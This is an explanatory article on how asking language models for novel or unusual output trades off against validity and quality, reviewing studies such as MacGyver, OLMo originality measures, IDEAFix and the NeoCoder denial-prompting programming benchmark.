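# Novelty and Validity in Language Model Proposals

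## What is traded when a model is asked for something unusual

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions and to propose research ideas, computer programs, designs and ways round practical problems. A user who finds the proposals too familiar can add a *novelty instruction*, which is wording in the prompt that asks for something rare, surprising or unlike existing work. An unusual proposal may turn out better than a familiar one, but it may also break a condition that the user set or fail when someone tries it. Machine learning researchers and psychologists have both studied this trade-off, but they have often measured different things under the same names.

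A puzzle that originated with the psychologist Karl Duncker shows the tradeoff between novelty and validity on a small scale. Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a version of it to train the people who graded answers for *MacGyver*, a collection of 1,683 problems about everyday objects. A candle, a sturdy paper box without a lid, thumbtacks and matches lie on a desk against a wall. The task is to fix the candle to the wall using only these items, so that no wax drips onto the desk.

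A familiar answer glues the candle to the wall with melted wax and uses the box as a container to catch the drips. A less familiar answer tacks the box to the wall and uses it as a shelf for the candle. Tian and colleagues class both as feasible and the second as more efficient. A bracket bent from a coat hanger would also be unusual, but a coat hanger is not among the items supplied. Another answer, which the graders' instructions mark as infeasible, attaches the candle directly to the wall with the thumbtacks. It uses only the listed items, but the tacks probably wouldn't hold the candle up.

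Each of these answers is a *proposal*, one candidate output that someone can check or use. A *constraint* is a condition a proposal must meet, such as passing tests, using only the given tools or fitting a budget. The *validity rate* is the share of proposals that meet all the stated constraints, so it depends on which constraints are stated. Of the four candle answers, three use only the supplied items and two would hold a candle up. *Feasibility* is how practical people judge a proposal to be, usually before anyone has tried it. *Originality* is how far a proposal differs from a named reference set, such as training data, human solutions or earlier proposals. The box on the wall is original compared with what most people try first, but not compared with psychology textbooks. *Novelty* is a looser word for newness in general. *Quality* is how well a proposal does its job, on a scale chosen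 by the study.

In the candle puzzle, the unusual answer is also the best one. Tian and colleagues built their collection around such cases, and 82% of the solvable problems require using an object in a way its makers did not intend. Novel answers are therefore not necessarily worse, and experiments are needed to show whether asking a model for novelty lowers the quality of its answers.

### Rules a machine can check, and judgements it cannot

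Computer programs offer the clearest constraints. For *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that describe an input and leave open what the model's program should compute from it. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns some output, which a computer can check consistently. The rule is weak, though, because a program that returned the number 7 for every input would pass.

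The rule "use only the listed items" is harder to check than it looks. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem about fogged diving goggles. The listed items include hand soap, a towel and a water gun, but the problem states that the soap bottle is empty. The model's answer spreads a thin layer of hand soap inside the lenses. A program that only compared names would accept that step, because soap is on the list. The answer also calls for a tap, which is not on the list. The grader, itself a language model, flagged the empty bottle and gave the answer one point out of five.

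Only a minority of the failures on these problems break stated rules. Tian and colleagues sorted the mistakes in 200 infeasible solutions from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and found that 16.9% involved unavailable tools and 9.5% ignored a stated constraint. The largest group, 42.4%, used an available tool in a physically impossible way, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. The prompts asked for feasible and efficient solutions, not unusual ones, so these figures don't measure the effect of asking for novelty.

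The physical errors persist in later models. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, tested ten models on about 14,000 tasks that require putting an object to a new use. The models could often pick a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and the property that makes it work. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that also take images. These models may propose a use that sounds creative even though the part they chose lacks the physical attributes the task needs.

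Judges differ on such cases. Three people graded each answer in the MacGyver benchmark, with substantial but imperfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They disagreed more often about whether a workable solution was efficient. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to graders who don't know the best solution and so may give a clumsy one full marks. Graders seem especially likely to misjudge unfamiliar proposals, rating them too high or too low.

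### Novelty, impact and feasibility

Psychologists commonly define creativity as novelty plus appropriateness, where "appropriate" means suited to a purpose. Other versions use "originality and effectiveness", and *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* argues that even this widely accepted wording is ambiguous. The word "appropriate" makes a trade-off hard to measure because it can mean that an idea would do a lot of good or that somebody could carry it out.

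Chan and Schunn (2023), in *The Importance of Separating Appropriateness into Impact and Feasibility*, propose measuring an idea's appropriateness as two things, impact and feasibility. Impact is how much the idea would help, "assuming it works". Feasibility is how easy it would be to implement, given the barriers in the way. Flying machines before the Wright brothers did not fly, so they had low feasibility despite their high potential impact.

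Chan and Schunn tested whether people can distinguish an idea's impact from its feasibility, using 318 ideas the public had submitted to OpenIDEO, a website that collects proposals for solving social problems. At least six people with relevant training or work experience rated each idea from 1 to 6 for novelty, impact and feasibility. Among the ideas for making elections accessible, secure online voting scored high on both impact (4.8) and feasibility (4.7). A long-term project to design the ideal polling place scored similarly on impact (4.3) but low on feasibility (2.2). Having children accompany their parents to the polls scored high on feasibility (4.0) but low on impact (2.3).

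Across all the ideas, the correlation with feasibility was only 0.29 for impact and 0.00 for novelty, so the more novel ideas were, on average, no harder to carry out. This is a reason not to assume that novelty comes at the expense of feasibility, but the data are finished ideas that people chose to post, and nobody had asked some contributors to be more unusual than others. The ratings were also noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero, and raters had been told to leave feasibility aside when judging impact, which would tend to weaken the correlation between those two scores.

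Chan and Schunn used a statistical model of topics to estimate how far apart an idea's cited sources of inspiration were. Ideas that combined distant sources received lower feasibility ratings, with no clear change in impact. Ideas whose sources were far from the problem itself received lower impact ratings, with no clear change in feasibility. A single score for appropriateness would have hidden which rating fell in each case.

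Many machine learning studies use such a single score. Padmakumar and colleagues grade solutions to household problems by adding up points for using only the given resources, understanding their properties, respecting physical limits, being practical and being clearly explained. If a novelty instruction lowers the total, readers cannot tell from that number whether the model broke more rules or explained its solutions less clearly.

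### Three ways to average quality

Even with an agreed quality scale, whether quality fell depends on which proposals are included in the sum. Suppose a user runs each of three prompts ten times and scores every valid proposal from 1 to 10. The scores below are invented. A dash marks a proposal that broke a constraint, which counts as zero.

| Prompt | Ten scores | Validity rate | Average over all ten | Average among valid | Best |
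|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, – | 90% | 4.9 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Mild novelty instruction | 7, 6, 8, 6, 7, 5, –, –, –, – | 60% | 3.9 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Strong novelty instruction | 9, 3, 2, 4, 3, –, –, –, –, – | 50% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 9 |

As the instruction to be unusual gets stronger, the average score over all proposals falls, the average among valid proposals rises and then falls, and the best score keeps rising. When invalid proposals count as zero, the average over all proposals equals the validity rate multiplied by the average among the valid ones (for the mild instruction, 0.6 × 6.5 = 3.9). The overall average can therefore fall while the valid proposals improve, if the validity rate drops enough.

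Which column to read depends on how the proposals will be used. Someone who uses every output unchecked gets the average over all of them, or something worse if failures do damage. Someone with reliable tests that are easy to run can discard the failures and consider only the rest. The average among valid proposals can still mislead. If a new prompt turned the five plain proposals that scored 5 into failures and left the others unchanged, that average would rise from 5.4 to 6.0, although no proposal had improved.

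For many creative jobs, only the best proposal matters. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) points out that most organisations looking for an innovation would prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 merely good ones, whereas a factory would prefer the reverse. In the paper's model, the quality of the chosen idea depends on the average quality of the ideas, their number, the spread in their quality and the group's ability to recognise good ones. An instruction to be novel that lowers the average may still improve the chosen idea if it widens the spread enough and someone can identify the best idea. The groups in the paper's experiment were poor at identifying it.

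A model's average accuracy can be far below its accuracy when only the best of several answers counts. On the MacGyver benchmark, GPT-4's answers were correct 63.0% of the time on average. When human graders took the best of several answers to each problem, about four on average, the figure was 92.3%. The second figure is an upper limit because it assumes a perfect judge who always picks the best answer.

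Shypula and colleagues found a similar split when they measured variety instead of quality. They compared base models with *preference-tuned* models, which developers have trained further on judgements about which outputs are better. The tuned models' valid programs varied less in what they computed than the base models' did. But across all outputs, including those that failed, the tuned models produced more variety that was also valid, because many more of their programs ran.

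### Moving along a frontier and shifting it

A trade-off frontier shows the best available combinations of originality and quality. On a chart with originality on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis, each point represents one model at one setting. The frontier is made up of the points that no other point beats on both measures. *Moving along* the frontier to gain originality means accepting some loss of quality. A method *shifts the frontier outward* if it gives more of one without reducing the other.

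Padmakumar and colleagues drew such charts for OLMo, a family of small language models whose training data is public. They measured originality as the share of short word sequences in an output that do not appear in that data. On children's stories, asking the seven-billion-parameter version for rare and high-quality output raised originality from 0.42 to 0.45 (for five-word sequences) and lowered quality from 0.85 to 0.78, on scales from 0 to 1, which is roughly a move along the frontier. On lines of poetry, the version further trained to follow instructions showed an outward shift from the base model, with higher originality (0.71 against 0.41) and higher quality (0.62 against 0.39).

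A change can also lower both quality and originality, which puts the result inside the frontier. On household problems from the MacGyver collection, the same request for novelty lowered quality from 0.62 to 0.55 and originality from 0.56 to 0.52, even though the prompt advised the model to avoid infeasible steps. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the model produced degenerate text. Their originality measure also measures wording, so it would count a well-known trick as original if the phrasing were fresh and would miss a new use for a box if it were described in stock phrases.

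The study's headline score, novelty, is the harmonic mean of originality *o* and quality *q*, 2*oq*/(*o* + *q*), which stays low if either one is low. An output with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores only 0.18. But the score can still rise while quality falls, as it did on the stories, so a higher novelty score in such a study does not mean that the proposals got better.

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that every change to the sampling settings that made text more novel also made it worse. It used the text's predictability as a proxy for quality. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, had a better trade-off between novelty and quality than the older type they replaced.

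### Different ways to push for novelty

Researchers and users have several ways to get less familiar output:

- A novelty instruction asks for unusual, rare or unexpected output in the prompt.
- Denial prompting repeatedly forbids techniques or concepts the model has just used, so that it must find others.
- Temperature is a sampling setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities for the next token; higher values let rarer tokens through.
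- Steering alters the model's internal activity while it generates text, in a direction that researchers have linked to more creative output.
- A novelty filter leaves generation alone and afterwards rejects proposals that look too familiar.

Evidence about one of these methods may not apply to another. On the household problems, where the written request for novelty lowered originality, Padmakumar and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased originality from 0.52 to 0.70 but reduced quality from 0.46 to 0.29. They tested temperature on the base model and the written request on the instruction-tuned one, so the two results differ in both model and method. A filter acts only after the model has made a proposal, so it cannot make the model break a rule it would otherwise have kept. It can still lower the validity rate of the remaining proposals if the familiar ones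 it discards were the most likely to work.

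## Prompting experiments that ask for unusual answers

Padmakumar and colleagues tested written requests for novelty on three tasks. One used the household problems from the MacGyver collection, which have the tightest physical constraints of the three. In another, the model continued a children's story written in words that a three- or four-year-old would know. In the poetry task, it wrote a single line to fit a request, such as a line about a ray that ends in the word "sea". The researchers took 250 prompts for each task and collected one answer to each from OLMo-7B-Instruct, the instruction-trained OLMo model from 2024.

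### A score that combines originality and quality

The researchers measured the share of unseen word sequences in an answer by cutting it into overlapping sequences of four, five or six words and searching the training data for each one. They chose these lengths because shorter sequences nearly always appear in the data and longer ones almost never do. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the quality of each answer from one to five, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1.

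One line of poetry shows how the combined score, the harmonic mean of originality and quality, works in practice. The line, from the researchers' graded examples, is "A trembling ray of light that crosses the sea". Its nine words contain five overlapping five-word sequences, and it received four points out of five, which this example treats as a quality of 0.8. Suppose that two of the five sequences are missing from the training data, so that originality is 0.4. The combined score is then:

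2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53

A stranger line with three unseen sequences (originality 0.6) and a lower quality of 0.6 would score higher, at 0.60.

The score also gives partial credit to a line that breaks its instructions. Another graded line, "Not proof enough such object", had to end in a word that rhymes with "remain". It doesn't, but the grader gave it one point for the attempt. The line has only one five-word sequence, so its originality is either 0 or 1. If the sequence is new, and one point counts as a quality of 0.2, the line scores 0.33, even though it would have failed a check on the rhyme alone.

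### Asking for novelty and forbidding earlier ideas

Padmakumar and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on the instruction-trained model. One asked for novelty. For the household problems, this prompt described the task and gave several groups of tips, such as listing unconventional uses for each tool, checking each step against basic physics and using only the tools available. It ended by asking the model to think first and then give a creative, high-quality answer that did not rely on word sequences from its training data.

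The other method was denial prompting, which ran for three rounds. After each round, GPT-4o listed the main concepts in the answer, such as the themes of a story, the metaphor in a line of poetry or the way a solution used each object. The researchers then told the model in the next prompt not to use those concepts.

The table shows average quality, average originality and the average combined score of the top 10% of answers. The last two columns use six-word sequences.

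| Task | Prompt | Quality | Originality | Combined score, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Plain | 0.852 | 0.680 | 0.882 |
| Stories | Asking for novelty | 0.780 | 0.694 | 0.842 |
| Stories | Denial prompting | 0.738 | 0.730 | 0.845 |
| Poetry | Plain | 0.617 | 0.866 | 0.954 |
| Poetry | Asking for novelty | 0.591 | 0.896 | 0.926 |
| Poetry | Denial prompting | 0.591 | 0.899 | 0.914 |
| MacGyver | Plain | 0.620 | 0.781 | 0.846 |
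| MacGyver | Asking for novelty | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.834 |
| MacGyver | Denial prompting | 0.555 | 0.780 | 0.844 |

Both methods lowered average quality on all three tasks but raised originality on stories and poetry. Padmakumar and colleagues count the results on these two tasks as improvements in the combined score, though small ones. On poetry, with six-word sequences, the score rose by 0.003 when the prompt asked for novelty and by 0.008 under denial prompting.

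On stories, even whether the combined score rises or falls depends on the length of the sequences. Asking for novelty raised the score by 0.019 with four-word sequences and by 0.003 with five-word sequences. With six-word sequences, judging by the averages in the table, it fell from about 0.76 to 0.73. The score is a harmonic mean of originality and quality, so it depends mostly on the smaller of the two. Few four-word sequences are new (17% under the plain prompt), so a small gain in originality can outweigh a larger loss of quality. Most six-word sequences are new, so the loss of quality matters more.

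On the household problems, asking for novelty lowered originality slightly for six-word sequences and clearly for four-word ones, from 0.297 to 0.230. The combined score dropped significantly under both methods.

When the prompt asked for novelty, quality fell by about 12% on the household problems, 8% on stories and 4% on poetry. This doesn't show that novelty instructions do most harm where constraints are tightest, because the poetry task also has strict rules, such as a required final word, and it lost the least. The order also changed under denial prompting, where stories lost more (13%) than household problems (10%). Padmakumar and colleagues propose instead that the prompts work better on standard writing tasks than on an unusual one like creative tool use. Three tasks are too few to separate the effect of tight constraints from the effect of an unfamiliar task.

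The denial prompts repeated all the tips from the prompts that asked for novelty and added the list of forbidden concepts, so comparing the two gives a rough estimate of the prohibition's effect. Average quality fell by a further 0.042 on stories, did not change on poetry, and rose by 0.007 on the household problems. The rise is surprising, since forbidding the first workable use of an object should leave fewer workable ones. These problems may have many solutions of similar quality, or a small model may often have used forbidden concepts anyway.

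### Whether the best answers improved

Padmakumar and colleagues checked whether the best answers improved even though the averages fell, using the average combined score of the top 10% of answers (25 per task). Across four-word and six-word sequences, the top answers scored lower with a novelty prompt than with the plain one in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was denial prompting on stories with four-word sequences, which raised the score by 0.031. The largest drops were on poetry, where the top answers scored nearly 0.1 lower with four-word sequences under both methods.

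This is indirect evidence against the idea that novelty prompts make the average answer worse but the best answers better. The researchers picked the top answers by combined score, so a brilliant solution in ordinary wording might not be among them. They also collected only one answer per prompt, so the top 10% come from different problems and probably include many of the easier ones. An experiment with one answer per problem cannot measure how novelty prompts change the best of ten solutions to the same problem, which is what a user who generates ten and keeps the best needs to know.

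### Other reasons why quality might have fallen

The prompts did more than ask for novelty. They were long, asked the model to reason before answering, and included some advice it could not use. The story prompt suggested increasing variety by sampling at a non-zero temperature, a setting that a developer controls and a model cannot change while writing. The request to avoid word sequences from the training data has a similar problem, because the model had no way to search that data. A seven-billion-parameter model may have done worse partly because the instructions were long and confusing. On the other hand, the household prompt's advice on feasibility should have helped, so a request to be unusual without that advice might have done more damage. A cleaner test would keep the prompt the same and add or remove one sentence.

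The model's grades are also imperfect. Two doctoral students in computer science graded 50 examples from each task using the same marking scheme as the model. The correlation between the model's grades and the students' average was 0.61 for poetry, 0.53 for stories and 0.62 for household problems. The two students' grades correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.70 to 0.78. Random grading errors largely cancel out over 250 answers, but a consistent bias does not. If the model marked down unusual solutions that would have worked, some of the measured fall in quality would come from the grading. The comparison with the students used held-out data and did not assess ordinary and unusual answers separately.

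Even accurate grades would only partly measure validity. The story grades cover relevance, coherence, consistency with the opening, grammar and a logical ending, none of which is a hard constraint like a list of available tools. On household problems, a flawed plan can still score well. One graded solution clears up a broken vase using a spatula, a tablecloth and a dustpan with a broken handle. The grader doubted that the dustpan would pick up small shards but still gave the plan four out of five.

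The originality half of the score has a weakness too. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*, point out that measures of shared wording fail to detect paraphrases. *Death of the Novel(ty)* compares such measures with 8,618 annotations by expert writers, who judged whether passages were novel, made sense and suited their context. In text from open-source models that had not been asked to be unusual, passages with more unseen word sequences tended to suit their context less well.

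### Showing novel examples instead of asking for them

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to get novelty without asking for it. They gave the base version of OLMo-7B, which had no instruction training, five worked examples before each task. They picked the examples at random in one condition and from the 10% of held-out examples with the highest combined scores in the other.

The novel examples raised quality slightly on all three tasks, from 0.766 to 0.778 on stories, from 0.394 to 0.409 on poetry and from 0.458 to 0.480 on household problems. Originality also rose on poetry and household problems but barely changed on stories. On household problems, the top 10% of answers improved too, by 0.022 to 0.051 depending on the sequence length. This is a small outward shift of the frontier on the task where asking for novelty had made both measures worse.

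How the examples were chosen may explain much of the difference. Because the combined score includes quality, the selected examples were good as well as original, and the model could imitate both. A written request for rare output does not show the model what a good unusual answer looks like. The comparison is inexact because the examples went to the base model and the written requests to the instruction-trained one. The gain from novel examples was also much smaller than the effect of further training. With these examples, the base model's quality on household problems was still well below the 0.620 that the instruction-trained model reached with a plain prompt.

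These figures come from the paper's first version, from April 2025. In October 2025 Padmakumar and colleagues published a revision with a new title, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*. It adds a newer family of models, OLMo-2, and uses better judgements of quality, so the exact numbers above are provisional. The main finding about prompts did not change. Larger models and further training reliably improved the combined score, while prompting and novel examples had a much smaller effect and often increased originality while lowering quality. The revised abstract groups novel examples with the other prompting methods, so the apparent advantage of novel examples on household problems is less certain than the general pattern.

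The experiment is hard to repeat on the strongest models because the originality score requires a searchable copy of the training data, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not publish. Researchers who work with those models have instead measured how much ideas differ from one another, or from the ideas a model gives by default.

### Simple requests and elaborate creativity methods

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared 25 prompts on five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. They wrote 81 short briefs for designs such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online, and made more versions of each by adding an adjective that was typical, atypical or surprising for the subject. The models listed as many solutions as they could.

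Most of the prompts had the model follow a method that human designers use, such as brainstorming, TRIZ (a technique for solving engineering problems) or SCAMPER (a checklist of ways to alter an existing product). Four prompts were designed for language models. One asked for answers beyond the obvious, including "wild, futuristic, or playful directions". Others used a method similar to denial prompting, in which the model sorts its first ideas into categories and then looks for ideas outside them.

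To score novelty, Carichon and colleagues converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the ideas produced by two control prompts. They also measured rarity, an idea's distance from all the ideas a model proposed for the same brief across all the prompts. Two of the prompts designed for language models and one version of brainstorming did best across the two measures. On novelty, TRIZ scored close to them or higher. SCAMPER and other elaborate methods did not necessarily help. Carichon and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "wild" and "unconventional" were the main reason the most successful prompts did well. They inferred this from the prompts' wording and did not test the words separately.

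The control prompt already asked for "diverse and creative solutions", so the experiment compares mild novelty instructions with stronger ones. The novelty measure is also somewhat biased towards the stronger ones, because its reference set includes ideas from the control prompts and almost any change of prompt would move ideas away from that set. Rarity is a fairer measure because its reference set includes ideas from every prompt.

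*IDEAFix* did not measure validity. Carichon and colleagues removed refusals, badly formatted lists and ideas of five words or fewer before scoring, and treated every remaining idea as equally usable. A ticketing system that could never work would count as highly novel if its description was far enough from the usual ones. The prompt that invites wild and futuristic ideas makes such proposals more likely, and the scores would not show it. Carichon and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover only idea generation, and recommend human ratings of usefulness as a next step.

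Carichon and colleagues also measured perplexity, which gives a hint about coherence. Perplexity is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and very high values often indicate garbled writing. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average novelty of the five models. Its median perplexity was 70, the lowest of the five, but its mean was 1,803 because a few outputs had extreme values. The researchers think these outliers had little effect on the embedding distances. Even so, embedding distance doesn't distinguish inventive ideas from incoherent ones, since both can lie far from the usual answers.

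Stronger prompts also did little to make the models differ from one another. Ideas from all five models clustered around digital technology, even when a prompt made individual ideas more novel. Surprising adjectives in the brief increased novelty and rarity but made the ideas within a list more alike. An instruction can therefore push a model away from its usual answers and into another narrow group of ideas.

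### Personas and prompts that make the model revise its ideas

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) examined why separate conversations with a model produce such similar ideas. They had GPT-4o propose ten fitness products per session, one at a time, and gave human participants the same task. They repeated the full design with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

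A language model's proposals resemble each other for two reasons. First, the model draws on roughly the same mixture of knowledge in every session, whereas different people know different things. A birdwatcher may propose a hiking app that follows bird migration, while a software engineer proposes a workout game. Second, early ideas in a session influence later ones. If the first proposal is a device that tracks progress, many of the others are likely to be devices with sensors and tracking.

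Personas address the first cause. The prompt gives the model the background of an ordinary person, such as a college student who loves Zumba, and each session uses a different person. Personas made ideas from different sessions more diverse, but they also made ideas within a session more alike, because the same persona stayed in the prompt throughout.

A reasoning prompt addresses the second cause. The model writes a set of short titles, revises them to differ from one another, and then expands them into full ideas. This reduced repetition within a session. Sessions that combined ordinary personas with the reasoning prompt produced the most diverse ideas, more diverse than those of the human participants.

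A persona prompt need not ask for anything unusual, and the reasoning prompt asks for ideas that differ from one another, so neither technique is quite a novelty instruction. A set of ten ordinary products can be diverse if each meets a different need. For a user who wants to avoid near-duplicates, that may be enough, and it may carry less risk than asking for something wild. But Deng and colleagues framed all their hypotheses around diversity, and their results do not establish whether a diverse set contains more products that could be built or that customers would want.

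Deng and colleagues also show that embedding similarity can reflect wording as well as ideas. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 (where 1 means identical), because the phrasing differed. A model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. They therefore sorted each product into categories instead of comparing embeddings. A prompt that asks for wild ideas probably changes a model's vocabulary as well as its ideas, so some of the novelty that Carichon and colleagues measured in *IDEAFix* may be a matter of style.

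These newer experiments address the objection that the OLMo results come from a small, old model, but only for diversity. They don't show whether the loss of quality on household problems would also shrink in a stronger model. There is some reason to expect it would, since Padmakumar and colleagues found that larger models and further training improved quality, and a model that follows instructions better should be better able to give unusual answers that stay within the rules. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) scores answers to MacGyver problems separately for novelty, diversity and task fulfilment, and examines the effects of model size, temperature and reasoning. Using those scores on one current model, with and without a one-sentence request for an unusual solution, would show how much the request reduces task fulfilment.

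## Programming problems with familiar techniques forbidden

On the household problems, a grader had to judge whether a spatula and a tablecloth would clear up broken glass. A computer program can be tested on inputs with known answers, and the result doesn't depend on who grades it. Programming problems therefore provide the clearest evidence of how much validity a model loses when pushed away from familiar solutions.

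Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced denial prompting in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* to create programming problems that forbid familiar techniques. They published the problems as a dataset called NeoCoder. Padmakumar and colleagues later adapted the method to stories, poetry and tool use.

### How the bans build up

The dataset starts from 199 recent problems on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. All have the site's easiest difficulty rating, because well-known open models performed almost at random on harder ones. For each problem, the researchers collected 30 correct programs written by people.

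GPT-4 then worked through each problem in up to five rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes a program to solve the problem.
2. In a separate request, GPT-4 identifies the techniques in that program, choosing from a fixed list of 34 that runs from "if statement" to "dynamic programming".
3. The procedure picks one of those techniques at random, skipping any that it has already banned, and adds an instruction not to use it.
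4. GPT-4 tries the problem again under all the bans so far, with its earlier attempts still in the conversation.

One problem is to split a list of numbers into pairs, each giving the coordinates of a point. Its five bans, in order, are on for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples. GPT-4 ran out of new techniques to ban on some problems, so 199 problems have a version with one ban, 176 have a version with four, and only 97 have a version with five.

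The researchers then gave every model they tested the same lists of banned techniques, so a model other than GPT-4 may be barred from a technique it would never have used.

### Scoring a program

Each program gets two marks. The first, *v*, is 1 if the program passes all the tests and uses no banned technique, and 0 otherwise. The second, *d*, is the share of the program's techniques that appear in none of the 30 human solutions. Over *n* problems with the same number of bans, the three scores are:

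- convergent score = (1/*n*) × Σ *v*
- divergent score = (1/*n*) × Σ *d*
- combined score, which Lu and colleagues call NeoGauge = (1/*n*) × Σ (*v* × *d*)

The convergent score is a validity rate, the share of programs that pass the tests and obey the bans. The divergent score measures originality relative to the human solutions and includes programs that don't work.

The paper's worked example is Codeforces problem 1829B, which asks for the longest run of zeros in a list of zeros and ones. With no bans, GPT-4 wrote a valid program whose techniques all appeared in the human solutions, so *v* = 1, *d* = 0 and the product is 0. After one ban, it wrote a program with three techniques, of which only recursion (a function that calls itself) was missing from the human solutions, so *d* = 1/3. That program was not valid, so *v* = 0 and the product is again 0. Averaged over the two programs, the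 convergent score is 0.5 and the divergent score is 0.17. The combined score is 0 because neither program was both valid and original.

Recursion is a standard programming technique. It counts as new here only because none of the 30 people used it on this problem. A truly unfamiliar algorithm could fit only under the list's catch-all entry, "misc".

### What happened to GPT-4

Lu and colleagues ran GPT-4 once on each problem, using a version from late 2023. The table gives its results in percentages.

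| Bans | Problems | Passed the tests | Obeyed every ban | Did both (convergent) | New techniques (divergent) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 16.1 | 100.0 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 199 | 11.6 | 75.4 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 198 | 7.1 | 46.0 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 194 | 5.2 | 33.0 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 176 | 2.3 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 97 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 |

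(The first row's 16.1 and 16.2 should match. The paper seems to have divided one by 199 problems and the other by 198.)

Two bans cut the share of valid programs from about 16% to under 4%. With no bans, 32 programs passed the tests. With two bans, 14 passed, but 7 of those used a banned technique, which left 7 valid programs. Failed tests therefore account for 18 of the 25 valid programs lost, and broken bans account for the other 7.

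Breaking a ban did not reliably help a program pass the tests. With one ban, 7 of the 49 programs that broke it passed (14%), compared with 16 of the 150 that obeyed it (11%). With two bans, the rates were 7% and 8%. These counts are small, and GPT-4 may have broken the bans mostly on problems that were hard for it anyway.

The other models started lower or fell faster. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had a convergent score of 2.5% with no bans, 0.5% with one and zero with more. CodeGemma-7B, a small Google model for programming, scored 1.5% with no bans and zero with any. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 19.2% with no bans, higher than GPT-4, but dropped sharply once techniques were banned. Lu and colleagues suspect that Llama's training data included Codeforces problems and their solutions.

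All these scores come from models from 2023 and early 2024, when GPT-4 failed even the easiest competition problems five times out of six. They are useful for seeing how performance varies across bans, but they are weak evidence of what a current model can do.

### How much of the fall is built in

Lu and colleagues interpret the results as the trade-off they expected between quality and novelty, but part of the fall in the convergent score follows from how the score is defined. If a model ignored every ban and kept writing the same programs, they would work as well as before. The convergent score would still fall with each new ban, because more of the programs would contain a forbidden technique.

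The plain pass rate avoids this issue because it ignores the bans, and it also fell, from 16.1% to 7.1% after two bans. The shrinking set of problems cannot explain that drop, because only one problem had dropped out by then. It could explain some of the later change, because the 97 problems with five bans are those on which GPT-4 kept using techniques that were not yet banned, and these problems may be harder or easier than the rest.

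GPT-4 wrote more faulty programs when it had to avoid familiar techniques, but the prompt did not include a request for originality. When told not to use a for loop, the model could comply by using a while loop, which is just as ordinary. A model told to be novel could keep its loops and depart from the usual solution somewhere else, where a change might cause fewer errors. It could also stray further from anything that works. The bans show the effect of losing particular tools, and a request to be unusual could cause more errors than that or fewer.

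Some of the most restricted problems may also have no reasonable solution. To check, the researchers counted how many of the human programs happened to avoid the banned techniques. With one or two bans, human programs met the conditions far more often than the models' did, so workable solutions existed. With more than three bans, almost no human programs qualified. Those problems may still be solvable, since nobody had asked the human programmers to avoid anything, but with so few human examples, GPT-4's scores of zero are hard to interpret.

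### Originality among the programs that worked

GPT-4's divergent score rose from 4.5% with no techniques banned to 15.3% with five banned. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that models look for more creative solutions in unusual conditions. The two weaker models do not fit that explanation, because GPT-3.5 stayed between 3.7% and 6.0% and CodeGemma-7B between 4.2% and 6.3%, whatever the number of bans.

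The divergent score can also rise even when the program gains no new technique. For example, a program that uses a loop, an if statement and recursion scores 1/3 if only recursion is new. If a ban removes the if statement and nothing replaces it, the score rises to 1/2.

Dividing the combined score by the convergent score gives the average originality of the valid programs. For GPT-4, this was about 6% with no techniques banned, 17% with one and 25% with two. As bans were added, fewer programs worked, and those that did had less in common with the human solutions. The combined score rose from 1.0% to 1.4% after the first ban, but on 199 problems that gain amounts to less than one fully original program.

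None of this measures how good a valid proposal is. Every program that passes the tests and obeys the bans counts the same, whether it is faster than the usual solution or needlessly convoluted.

Lu and colleagues also tried four ways to improve the models' reasoning. They concluded that none raised both the convergent and the divergent score, but their figures show that Monte Carlo tree search did so for CodeGemma-7B. This method explores many possible continuations of a program and uses test results to decide which to pursue. With no bans, it raised the convergent score from 1.5% to 12.1% and the divergent score from 5.2% to 13.0%. With one ban, the scores rose from zero to 3.0% and from 6.3% to 14.9%. The search raised both scores until there were four bans, when the gain in valid programs disappeared.

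### The same problems with later models

In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on the NeoCoder problems with five techniques banned. The models date from December 2023 to April 2025 and include GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Fourteen had a convergent score of zero. The other three scored about 1%, or one program out of 97.

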